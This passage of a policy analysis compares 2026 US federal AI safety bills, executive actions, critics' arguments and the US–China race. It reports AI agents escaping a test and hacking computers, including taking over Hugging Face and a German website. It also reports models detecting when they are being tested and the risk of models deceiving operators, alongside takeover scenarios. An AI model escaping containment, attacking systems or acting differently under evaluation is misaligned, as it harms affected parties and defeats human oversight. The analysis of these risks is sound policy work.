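Gold's sources thought only a fourth proposal had a chance of passing before 2027. Senate majority leader John Thune negotiated it with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The draft was not public when senators attended Sanders's briefing, so the details below come from people who knew about the talks.

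Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that the negotiators were considering a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was meeting this duty and could send government auditors to test its products. Federal courts would have a role if the government wanted to stop the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision there. The same part of the bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

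A duty of care is flexible because what counts as reasonable can change with the technology. But companies would not know in advance exactly what the law required, and Rozen could not find out what "reasonable" would mean. The reports also give no size threshold for the companies the duty would cover.

It was also unclear which dangers the law would cover. Cruz described legislation on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the greatest risks posed by AI models". Cruz's version might not cover agents that escape a test and break into computers, the event that had alarmed Congress. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, took part in the discussions and later released her own framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

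| | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Same threshold, with more duties for richer companies | Hosted models with over $100 million of computing and $500 million in yearly revenue | No threshold reported |
| Tests and reports | Government tests | Incident reports in 72 hours; outside reviews | Incident reports in 15 days; no tests | Proof of reasonable care; possible government tests |
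| Who judges | Department of Energy | Licensed verifiers; commerce secretary in an emergency | Department of Homeland Security | Commerce secretary, with a role for courts |
| After a failure | No release for refusing to take part; no penalty for a bad result | Recommendations; suspension if danger is imminent | Restrictions or shutdown after an incident | Possible block on release |
| State laws | Not overridden | Overridden on three subjects | Only open-records laws overridden | Some overridden |

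### What OpenAI and Amodei proposed

On 9 September, the day of Sanders's letter, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, published a post asking Congress to pass national AI safety rules before it adjourned. According to Gold, Lehane wrote that several serious proposals were already circulating and called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection".

OpenAI had made a more specific proposal in June. It wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, to run mandatory evaluations of the most capable models. But it said the office should not be able to "approve or block deployments", according to Transformer. This is similar to S. 2938, under which companies must submit to testing but need not act on the results.

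Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for considerably more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He opposes a general pause but wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and give the government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

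The wait is the most original part of the plan. Unlike a delay in selling the model, it would apply to what a company does internally, which S. 2938 does not regulate. It would also slow progress most when progress is fastest. If a new generation normally takes six months, an extra 60 to 90 days makes it take a third to a half longer. If AI sped up research so that a generation took one month, the same wait would make it take three to four times as long. Cotra's takeover scenario depends on that kind of acceleration.

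These figures assume that the company makes no progress during the wait, but it could keep working with its older models. It could also avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements, none of them "much stronger" than the last. To prevent this, the law would need to compare each model with the one in use at the previous wait. Still, even 60 days would give evaluators ten times as long as METR's team spent at OpenAI.

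### Whether testing would catch a dangerous model

Models' ability to detect tests is a problem for every proposal that relies on testing. Neo Research, a safety group in Asia, found that DeepSeek v4 Pro and other Chinese models were increasingly likely to mention in their reasoning that someone might be testing them, Transformer reported. S. 2938 provides for "blind model evaluations" where feasible, but does not explain the term. If it means that testers don't know whose model they are testing, such evaluations would reduce favouritism but not the model's ability to detect a test.

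Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the FRONTIER Act handles changing technology well because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law, so verifiers can change their methods as models change. Fathom, which supports the bill, adds that verifiers would compete with one another and could lose their licences if their work proved unreliable.

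The first argument is persuasive because a verifier could examine how a company trained a model, what its monitors recorded and how staff responded to alerts without relying on the model to behave honestly during a test. The bill would also give verifiers a legal right to access records, staff and systems, which METR did not have at OpenAI. Verifiers would have to disclose any important limits on their access.

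Competition is a less convincing safeguard, because the company would choose and pay its verifier and could look for a lenient one. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and by threatening their licences if models they approved turn out to be inadequately protected. A verifier that had recommended the right repairs would keep its licence if the company ignored them. But the government might not discover a verifier's mistake until after a disaster. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which removes another reason to be strict.

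Testing can itself be dangerous, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Testers can't measure how well a model hacks without letting it try. A federal program would need better containment than OpenAI had, and would also have to prevent the theft of any model weights it received. S. 2938 provides for classified testing, which implies a secure site, but sets no specific standard for containment or for protecting weights.

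### Whether companies are shaping the rules to suit themselves

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. In AI, the charge usually means that the biggest companies want either rules their smaller rivals can't afford or weak rules that look strict.

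The complaint about small rivals doesn't apply well to the FRONTIER Act, because its most expensive duties cover only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI. The kill switch bill exempts companies that earn less than $500 million from a model. The complaint applies more to S. 2938, which has no exemption for small companies and has fines that start at $1 million a day. Few small companies can afford to train a model above 10^26 operations today, but more will be able to as computing gets cheaper.

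Amodei's plan would also significantly restrict Anthropic. A government that could block risky training could block Anthropic's, and the wait between generations would hold back whichever company had the strongest model while competitors caught up. Self-interest could still play a part, since a company already selling a strong product may find a slower race easier to tolerate than a newcomer would. But Sacks's objections were not only about Anthropic's influence. In June he had led efforts to stop Trump's executive order on voluntary testing, according to Transformer.

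The worry about weak rules is more serious, and safety advocates share it. AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the Senate draft before the public could read it, and OpenAI was the strongest supporter of those talks. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups thought the result might let the industry police itself. They have some reason to think so, because OpenAI's June position included compulsory tests but no power to block a release.

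The split between OpenAI and Anthropic also makes it hard to attribute the bills to a single industry lobby. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported in October that a bill from Anthropic defined a catastrophe as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, but that isn't evidence that Anthropic wrote it. Obernolte and Trahan had published their bill three months earlier, and California had used the same numbers in its 2025 law on frontier AI.

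If the government ran the tests, as Hawley and Blumenthal propose, the companies would not be paying the verifiers. The companies would still have some influence, because most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the firms that build them.

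## The case against new federal restrictions

In the four days before Sanders's briefing, President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Trump's adviser David Sacks argued against giving the federal government new powers over AI companies. Supporters of a pause and supporters of mandatory testing agree that it needs such powers.

Opponents of new federal restrictions were responding to Dario Amodei more than to Sanders. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk also called for more government oversight. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet.

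Trump replied on Monday 14 September in a series of posts on his social network, Truth Social. He wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. In another post, quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026), he mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". He also blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said it made only China happy.

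Johnson had been calmer the day before, saying that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and should resist imposing "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Sacks, the White House AI czar until March who now chairs the president's science and technology council, told the companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to.

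Trump, Johnson and Sacks all accept some regulation. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that on 13 September Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics. Johnson told NBC that "we have to put up some guardrails", and Sacks wants a single federal rulebook. But they don't want Congress to rush into restricting how companies build and release AI. They argue that the extinction warnings are unfounded, that regulation would reduce growth, that existing law and voluntary cooperation are enough, and that Congress would write bad laws in a panic.

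### Whether the warnings are a hoax

Trump called the warnings a hoax, which implies that the people giving them don't believe them. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, which is hard to explain if he was pretending.

Trump's post also weakens his argument. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would bankrupt the companies, their executives have no financial reason to invent a danger. Trump could reply with Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, that the executives expect the rules to hurt their rivals more, but he would then have to drop his claim that the rules would bankrupt their companies.

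Sacks makes a better argument, that the evidence is too weak. On 8 June he said AI had become "the new climate change", an imminent catastrophe that supposedly required government intervention but had "very little evidence to support it". He added that he was open to evidence and that "if there's actually a problem, we should do something about it", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

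Six weeks later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The incident is good evidence of a problem but weak evidence that AI will kill everyone. Sacks's view had changed little by 14 September, when he said "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

But someone who thinks the talk of extinction is nonsense could still want a safety law to cover models like Anthropic's Mythos, which Sacks himself described in the June interview as "at the level of a cyber weapon".

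Trump also had support from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who thinks people overstate the risks of AI. Trump phoned him during a podcast recording on 14 September, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm. Huang understands the technology well, but his company sells the chips that a pause would leave idle.

In another post that day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He thereby accepted that someone has to control AI, but his approach makes safety depend on who is in office, and his term ends in January 2029. If companies have automated their AI research by then, which Kokotajlo considers about as likely as not, the next president will inherit far more powerful systems.

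### What regulation would cost

Trump called AI and data centres the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", bigger than oil or the internet. According to a Fortune headline, Sacks said in May that "Stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". In June he pointed to the 172,000 new jobs in May, about twice what he said economists had expected, and credited AI with "a lot of that".

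Sacks was answering the claim that AI has already destroyed the job market, and the figure is fair evidence against it. But one month of hiring can't show how many of the jobs came from AI or how much a safety law would reduce employment.

As an example of regulation driving away investment, Trump said Google wanted to build "a massive Plant in Finland" because permits were too hard to get in the United States. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, noted that Google had announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish data centre sites, but that Trump cited no Google statement about permits. Even if he was right about the motive, the example concerns building permits, which can be hard to get even in a country with no AI safety law. Finland is also in the European Union, which regulates AI much more heavily than the United States does.

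The cost depends mostly on which restriction Congress chooses. Sanders's bill would stop companies from training any model above its computing threshold and would probably take some current products off the market, so Sacks's warning about the economy applies directly. The warning applies much less to the FRONTIER Act, which requires outside verifiers only for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI. A $50 million annual verifier's fee would be half a percent of that sum. Delay would probably cost such a company more than fees, but the FRONTIER Act lets it keep training and selling models unless officials find an imminent danger.

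In August, Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Airlines and drug companies show that regulation and profit can coexist, but a profitable industry can still bring useful products to market later than it should.

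Altman accepts that slowing down has drawbacks, but he wrote that it would be "well worth this cost" and that American competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. He runs one of the companies that would bear those drawbacks, which makes this more persuasive than the same remark from a campaigner. Johnson and Sacks answer that the drawbacks include losing ground to China.

### Whether lawsuits and goodwill are enough

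Sacks wants to rely on product liability, which gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm because people harmed by a defective product can sue its maker. Under this approach, regulators don't have to predict every danger, and careful companies don't have to wait for approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, pointed out that the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December, so victims won't have to prove that the maker was careless.

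Europe is an awkward model for Sacks, though, because liability there supplements regulation under the AI Act rather than replacing it.

Liability also works badly for the disasters that worry Hinton and Tegmark. A court can award damages only after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it owns. If an AI system caused $500 billion in damage and its maker had $100 billion, victims would go without most of the money, and the company would have had too little reason to prevent the damage. After an extinction, there would be nobody to sue. Product liability may not cover a case like the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI had never sold the main model involved. Hugging Face would probably have to sue on other grounds, such as negligence.

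Opponents also argue that companies can restrain themselves. Johnson told CNN that companies could stop their work at any time and had a "corporate responsibility" to make safe products. Sacks wrote that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them to agree not to build it. He told them to stop asking for an approval system and stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law so they could "form a cartel".

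This is a fair challenge to executives who ask Congress to forbid something they could stop doing now. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some training, though no law required it. But each worries that rivals will carry on, and antitrust law may forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back. Sacks's post wouldn't protect them, because an adviser can't bind the Justice Department or stop a customer from suing.

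He also questioned METR's independence, with some basis, since METR depends on AI companies for access. But that dependence is a better argument for a law than against one. OpenAI could set the limits of METR's inquiry because nothing obliged it to let the investigators in.

On 29 September, before a White House meeting with AI executives, Johnson said of the guardrails under discussion, "I hope it's voluntary." He expected the companies to cooperate because they "see the handwriting on the wall" and want to reassure investors and the public, according to Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are 'Voluntary'* (2026). He presumably meant the prospect of compulsory rules. If Congress ruled them out, companies would lose one of their main reasons to volunteer.

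### The executive order and its voluntary framework

The federal government already intervenes in AI more than Trump's posts suggest. Hours after returning to office in January 2025, Trump cancelled President Biden's order requiring frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes the administration's approach in the following months as hands-off.

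On 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing ceremony for an executive order of his own because he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and technology executives. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

Under the order, officials must develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a level above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency runs the tests. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. News reports described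 this more loosely as a review before public release. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance".

The administration announced on 3 August that the framework for these reviews was finished, but did not publish it. Gioino (2026) wrote in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly seen a draft and sent back edits.

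Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* compiled what was known about the framework, which covers models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" but defines neither term clearly. The framework exempted models that anyone can download, though officials were reportedly reconsidering. It also encourages companies to share a model only when it is nearly ready for release, then bars their staff from using it during the review. A company might have its staff use an earlier, less safe version instead.

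People on both sides of the argument criticised the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who is sceptical of AI regulation, accepted that the tests might need to be secret but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Brad Carson, who runs the pro-regulation group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the secrecy a "dangerous mistake". The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

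The framework is a narrow safeguard because it tests mainly for hacking ability. A model that raises no concern in those tests could still deceive its operators. The framework would also have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face agents, as would any review tied to release.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, a much stronger power that lets it restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Its directive forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, probably because Anthropic had no quick and reliable way to tell which users were foreign.

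The models came back on 1 July. In the meantime, the administration had pressed OpenAI to initially limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-vetted organisations, and OpenAI confirmed this on 26 June, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Officials acted on security fears, but some observers suspected that the government was using the law to punish a company it disliked, a view included in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic had been feuding with the administration for almost a year over military uses of Claude. The later limits on OpenAI, which had no such feud, make punishment a less convincing explanation, although both motives could have played a part. Trump is proud of the result and said in September that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

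### Whether this is licensing in practice

In October the legal affairs site Lawfare published an analysis whose title called the arrangement a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same argument from the left. Months earlier, when Trump signed the order, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, predicted that the voluntary program would really be involuntary.

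A licensing system bars companies from going ahead without the government's permission. The framework is not one, because it has no known penalty for a company that declines the review and releases its model anyway. Such a company would still be taking a large risk. In June, the Commerce Department took another company's best products off the market for 19 days, and nothing prevents it from doing so again.

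Still, both interventions happened before the August framework was finished. They show that officials will block a release when they are alarmed, but not how the framework works in an ordinary case. "Licensing in practice" reasonably describes what happened in June and is a plausible guess about what has happened since.

Trump's supporters can defend these actions as consistent. A president may think AI will not wipe out humanity and still worry that a foreign government could use it to hack a power station. Blocking one dangerous model for a few weeks also burdens the industry less than a permanent regulator would.

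That defence fits the government's choice of targets better than the way it acted. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order was consistent with the administration's approach, which has always favoured broad executive discretion over ordinary rules. This explanation fits the record best, because Trump opposes published rules that would bind both the companies and the government but is willing to control particular companies case by case. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy".

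It also weakens the argument about growth, because a company can plan for a 30-day review required by law more easily than for a sudden order. In August, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators complained that customers would turn to Chinese models if the government could withdraw American ones without warning. They asked which legal standards officials were applying and how a company could appeal. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that Chinese models attract customers mainly because of their price, but he agreed that Trump's "helter-skelter approach" had a chilling effect on American industry.

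### Whether Congress would legislate in a panic

Johnson's doubts about Congress are probably the strongest part of the case. He said the companies had "very different ideas on what the guardrails should be" and Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology. Sanders's bill has vague definitions, and Hawley and Blumenthal's has no test deadline, which gives his doubts some support.

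The Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the first draft of the FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill were all written before the Hugging Face incident became public, so panic does not explain most of the flaws in the bills. Congress had time to hold hearings on all three and correct their wording.

Congress faces a lack of expertise in every technical field. It usually sets a goal and leaves the details to an agency with specialists, as it did with medicines. Most of the AI bills would do the same.

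Johnson told NBC he would recall the House for a vote "if we had a solution". But the House normally reaches a solution through hearings and amendments, and he was about to send members home for six weeks, until after the November election. Solender observed that recent Congresses have passed large bipartisan laws mostly after crises, as with the infrastructure and semiconductor laws that followed the pandemic. If that pattern holds, waiting for a calm period could mean passing nothing, and a law passed after a worse incident would be more hurried than the ones Johnson turned down in September.

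### Divisions within the parties

Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke at a conference the day after Trump's posts. Barrett (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* that they agreed unchecked AI is dangerous and Washington is moving too slowly. Their agreement on the problem doesn't commit Bannon to Sanders's ban.

Bannon holds no office, so the Republicans in Congress are better evidence of a split. Hawley, Obernolte, Moran and Cruz have all worked with Democrats on AI legislation. In late November Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, urged Congress to step in and warned of the danger of having no international guardrails (CBS News, *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*). Democrats are divided too. By early August the policy arm of Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, had endorsed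 several House Democrats for the midterms.

Trump has called the backlash against AI a Democratic hoax. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, countered this with polling from the week of 20 September, in which Republican opposition to data centres was 47%. This is good evidence that the backlash is not only Democratic, but it doesn't measure support for safety rules, since people have other reasons to dislike data centres. In a Politico poll reported in August, for example, nearly 60% of Americans thought data centres raised electricity bills.

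Gallup asked a more relevant question in an older survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group. Between 25 April and 5 May 2025, adults were asked to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Overall, 80% chose to keep the rules and 9% chose faster development. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, as did 79% of Republicans.

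Respondents gave those answers more than a year before the summer's incidents, so the September panic can't have caused them. The wording probably raised the total somewhat, because it combined AI safety with data security, which almost everyone wants, and referred to maintaining rules, which sounds milder than imposing new ones. The survey is strong evidence that most Republican voters did not share Trump's preference for speed in 2025, but it doesn't show whether they would support a licence, a pause or a ban.

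## Whether a pause would give China the lead

Some politicians who want AI safety rules still oppose a pause because of China. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", since slowing down could hurt the United States if China set no similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted better safeguards but opposed a pause. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

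Spelled out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. China's best AI models are only a few months behind America's.
2. China would carry on if the United States stopped.
3. The country with the best AI will gain decisive economic and military power.
4. An American pause would therefore hand that power to a rival and make the world less safe.

Sanders replies that AI beyond human control would threaten Americans and Chinese alike, so the two governments should agree to limit it, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons. If he is right, neither country would benefit from building such AI first.

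His reply supports a joint pause better than it supports his bill. The pause would start as soon as the bill became law, whatever China did, and the new department would work towards international agreements afterwards. Stopping first might show Beijing that Washington was serious, but it would also give away the main thing Washington could offer in return for a Chinese pause.

### How far behind China is

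Most measurements of the gap use open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the strongest of these are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier.

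The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew afterwards because Kimi stayed the same. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, when the gap was 52 days.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the gap on its general index has averaged four months since January 2026. The gap is wider in hacking ability, which Barry measured with a cybersecurity version of the index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between an OpenAI model from March (157) and one from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best closed models scored 171, but warned that some scores come from only a few tests.

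All these figures could understate the American lead. Raschka pointed out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Chinese developers may also do better on published tests than on unfamiliar ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. But comparisons of open-weight models could also overstate the lead, because they leave out any better models that Chinese companies keep private.

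So China is close behind, though "three months" is near the low end of the estimates. The gap in hacking is wider, but that is not very reassuring, because GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in a controlled test (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Pauses of three, six and twelve months

Suppose the United States leads by *L* months and pauses for *P* months, while China advances at *s* times its present speed. When the pause ends, the American lead is *L* − *sP*. A negative result means that China is ahead. With Raschka's gap of about three months, the results are:

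| What China does | 3-month pause | 6-month pause | 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its present pace | Level | China 3 months ahead | China 9 months ahead |
| Slows to half its pace | US 1.5 months ahead | Level | China 3 months ahead |
| Can only copy American models | Level | Level | Level |
| Also pauses | US 3 months ahead | US 3 months ahead | US 3 months ahead |

If the United States starts with a larger lead of six and a half months, as in hacking, and China keeps its current pace, the United States would still be half a month ahead after a six-month pause. After a twelve-month pause, China would lead by five and a half months if it kept its pace, or still be half a month behind if it had slowed to half that pace.

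The "copy" row is there because Chinese companies have trained their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. A company that relied entirely on distillation would catch up with the last American model and then have nothing better to learn from. The leading Chinese companies are probably not that dependent, but even partial dependence would slow China down during a pause.

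The same arithmetic suggests that a pause by the United States alone might do little to achieve Sanders's own goal of slowing AI. If China kept its pace, it would reach the American level after three months and keep advancing, so the pause would delay the world's most advanced AI by only about three months, however long it lasted. If China slowed to half its pace, a twelve-month pause would produce a nine-month delay.

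Sanders's open-ended pause could easily last more than a year. But the objection also applies to milder plans, such as Dario Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between generations of models. The first wait could use up most of a 93-day lead, unless China waited too or the company made good progress with its older models in the meantime.

### Chips and computing power

China would find it harder to pass the United States than to catch up, because it has far fewer AI chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best 2026 chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. With fewer and weaker chips, Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years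 behind until 2030, largely because American export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China's shortage of buildings and electricity is much less severe than its shortage of chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counted more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, thought China's enormous expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the gap. More power helps a country run less efficient chips, but China would still need to obtain enough of them.

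For a long pause, these numbers make the half-pace row more believable than the first row, but they don't prove it, since Chinese companies have come within a few months of the frontier despite the shortage. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) attributes their success to smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres just outside China, and distillation. In November the American government and AI companies acted against all three.

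A pause would make those restrictions more important. American companies that stopped training large models might have chips to spare, and the owners of data centres abroad would look for other customers. If Chinese developers could rent those chips, the pause would speed up their work.

### Whether China would stop

No public evidence suggests that China would stop on its own. But at the September hearing, the Arizona Democrat Ruben Gallego questioned the assumption that Beijing would let AI develop without limits. He doubted that a government that had "severely restricted the internet and social media" would let rogue agents operate freely in an economy it controls so closely.

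A government can keep tight control of its companies and still tell them to build the most powerful model they can, though Gallego has a point about agents that escape. Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, told the April panel that Sanders organised that China writes rules quickly, corrects them later, and avoids heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has the transcript. The rules that Xue and his fellow panellist Zeng Yi listed mostly cover data, generated content and the protection of children, and neither panellist described a limit on how capable a model may become.

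Still, both men wanted to cooperate. Zeng, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, said nobody had scientific evidence of a way to keep superintelligence safe. He mentioned a statement against building it that he, Xue and Max Tegmark had supported, presumably the petition that Geoffrey Hinton signed. But he said he did not oppose all powerful AI, and he hoped researchers would one day create a "super altruistic" kind.

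Xue called the idea of a race between the two countries an "inaccurate narrative". He suggested they start with shared safety standards and technical protocols, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He admitted that international efforts had so far been fragmented and that rivalry between the major AI powers made effective rules very hard to design.

The panel drew sharp criticism in Washington. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous "fantasy", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. Tegmark rejected this kind of argument. He told the panel about a boy who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, and said that legalising such harm for profit "because China makes absolutely no sense", Broadband Breakfast reported. That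 is a good answer to people who cite China to oppose child-safety rules, but it doesn't address a pause on frontier models, where China's progress does affect the result.

Zeng and Xue advise their government but do not speak for it. Their presence shows that respected Chinese experts share some of Hinton's fears, which makes talks worth trying, but it is weak evidence of what Xi Jinping would sign.

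### What a lead would be worth

American companies have been months ahead of Chinese ones throughout 2026 without gaining decisive power over China. At the present rate of progress, a Chinese lead of three months would probably not give China decisive power either. Hacking may be an exception, since a few months with a better tool can be enough to break into systems before their owners fix them.

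The argument becomes much stronger if AI takes over AI research. Ajeya Cotra thinks ten years of progress might then happen in one or two. At that pace, a three-month lead would equal 15 to 30 months of progress at today's speed, and the leader might use it to pull further ahead.

But this is also when Cotra most fears that companies will lose control of their systems. A country racing to stay ahead during this period would have the least time to check what it was building. Sanders's warning is therefore most plausible under the same conditions in which a short lead could be decisive.

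Whether a senator should support a pause depends heavily on how much worse they consider human extinction than Chinese dominance. A senator who considers it 20 times as bad should accept a pause that cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, unless it raises the chance of Chinese dominance by more than 20 points. But an American pause might not cut the risk of extinction at all if Chinese companies built the same dangerous systems a few months later. This is the strongest argument against the United States pausing alone, and it applies even for someone who agrees with Hinton about the danger.

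### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is beating China, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but he has begun talks with China. During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before, less than five months after he criticised Sanders's panel.

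The American name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the Chinese one says "AI". The governments had not agreed to discuss a ban on superintelligence in Sanders's sense.

Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel would also work better if companies had to report such incidents to their own governments quickly, because a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. OpenAI reportedly knew for weeks before the public did that its agents had taken over a German website.

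Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) put the next round in November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November, and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

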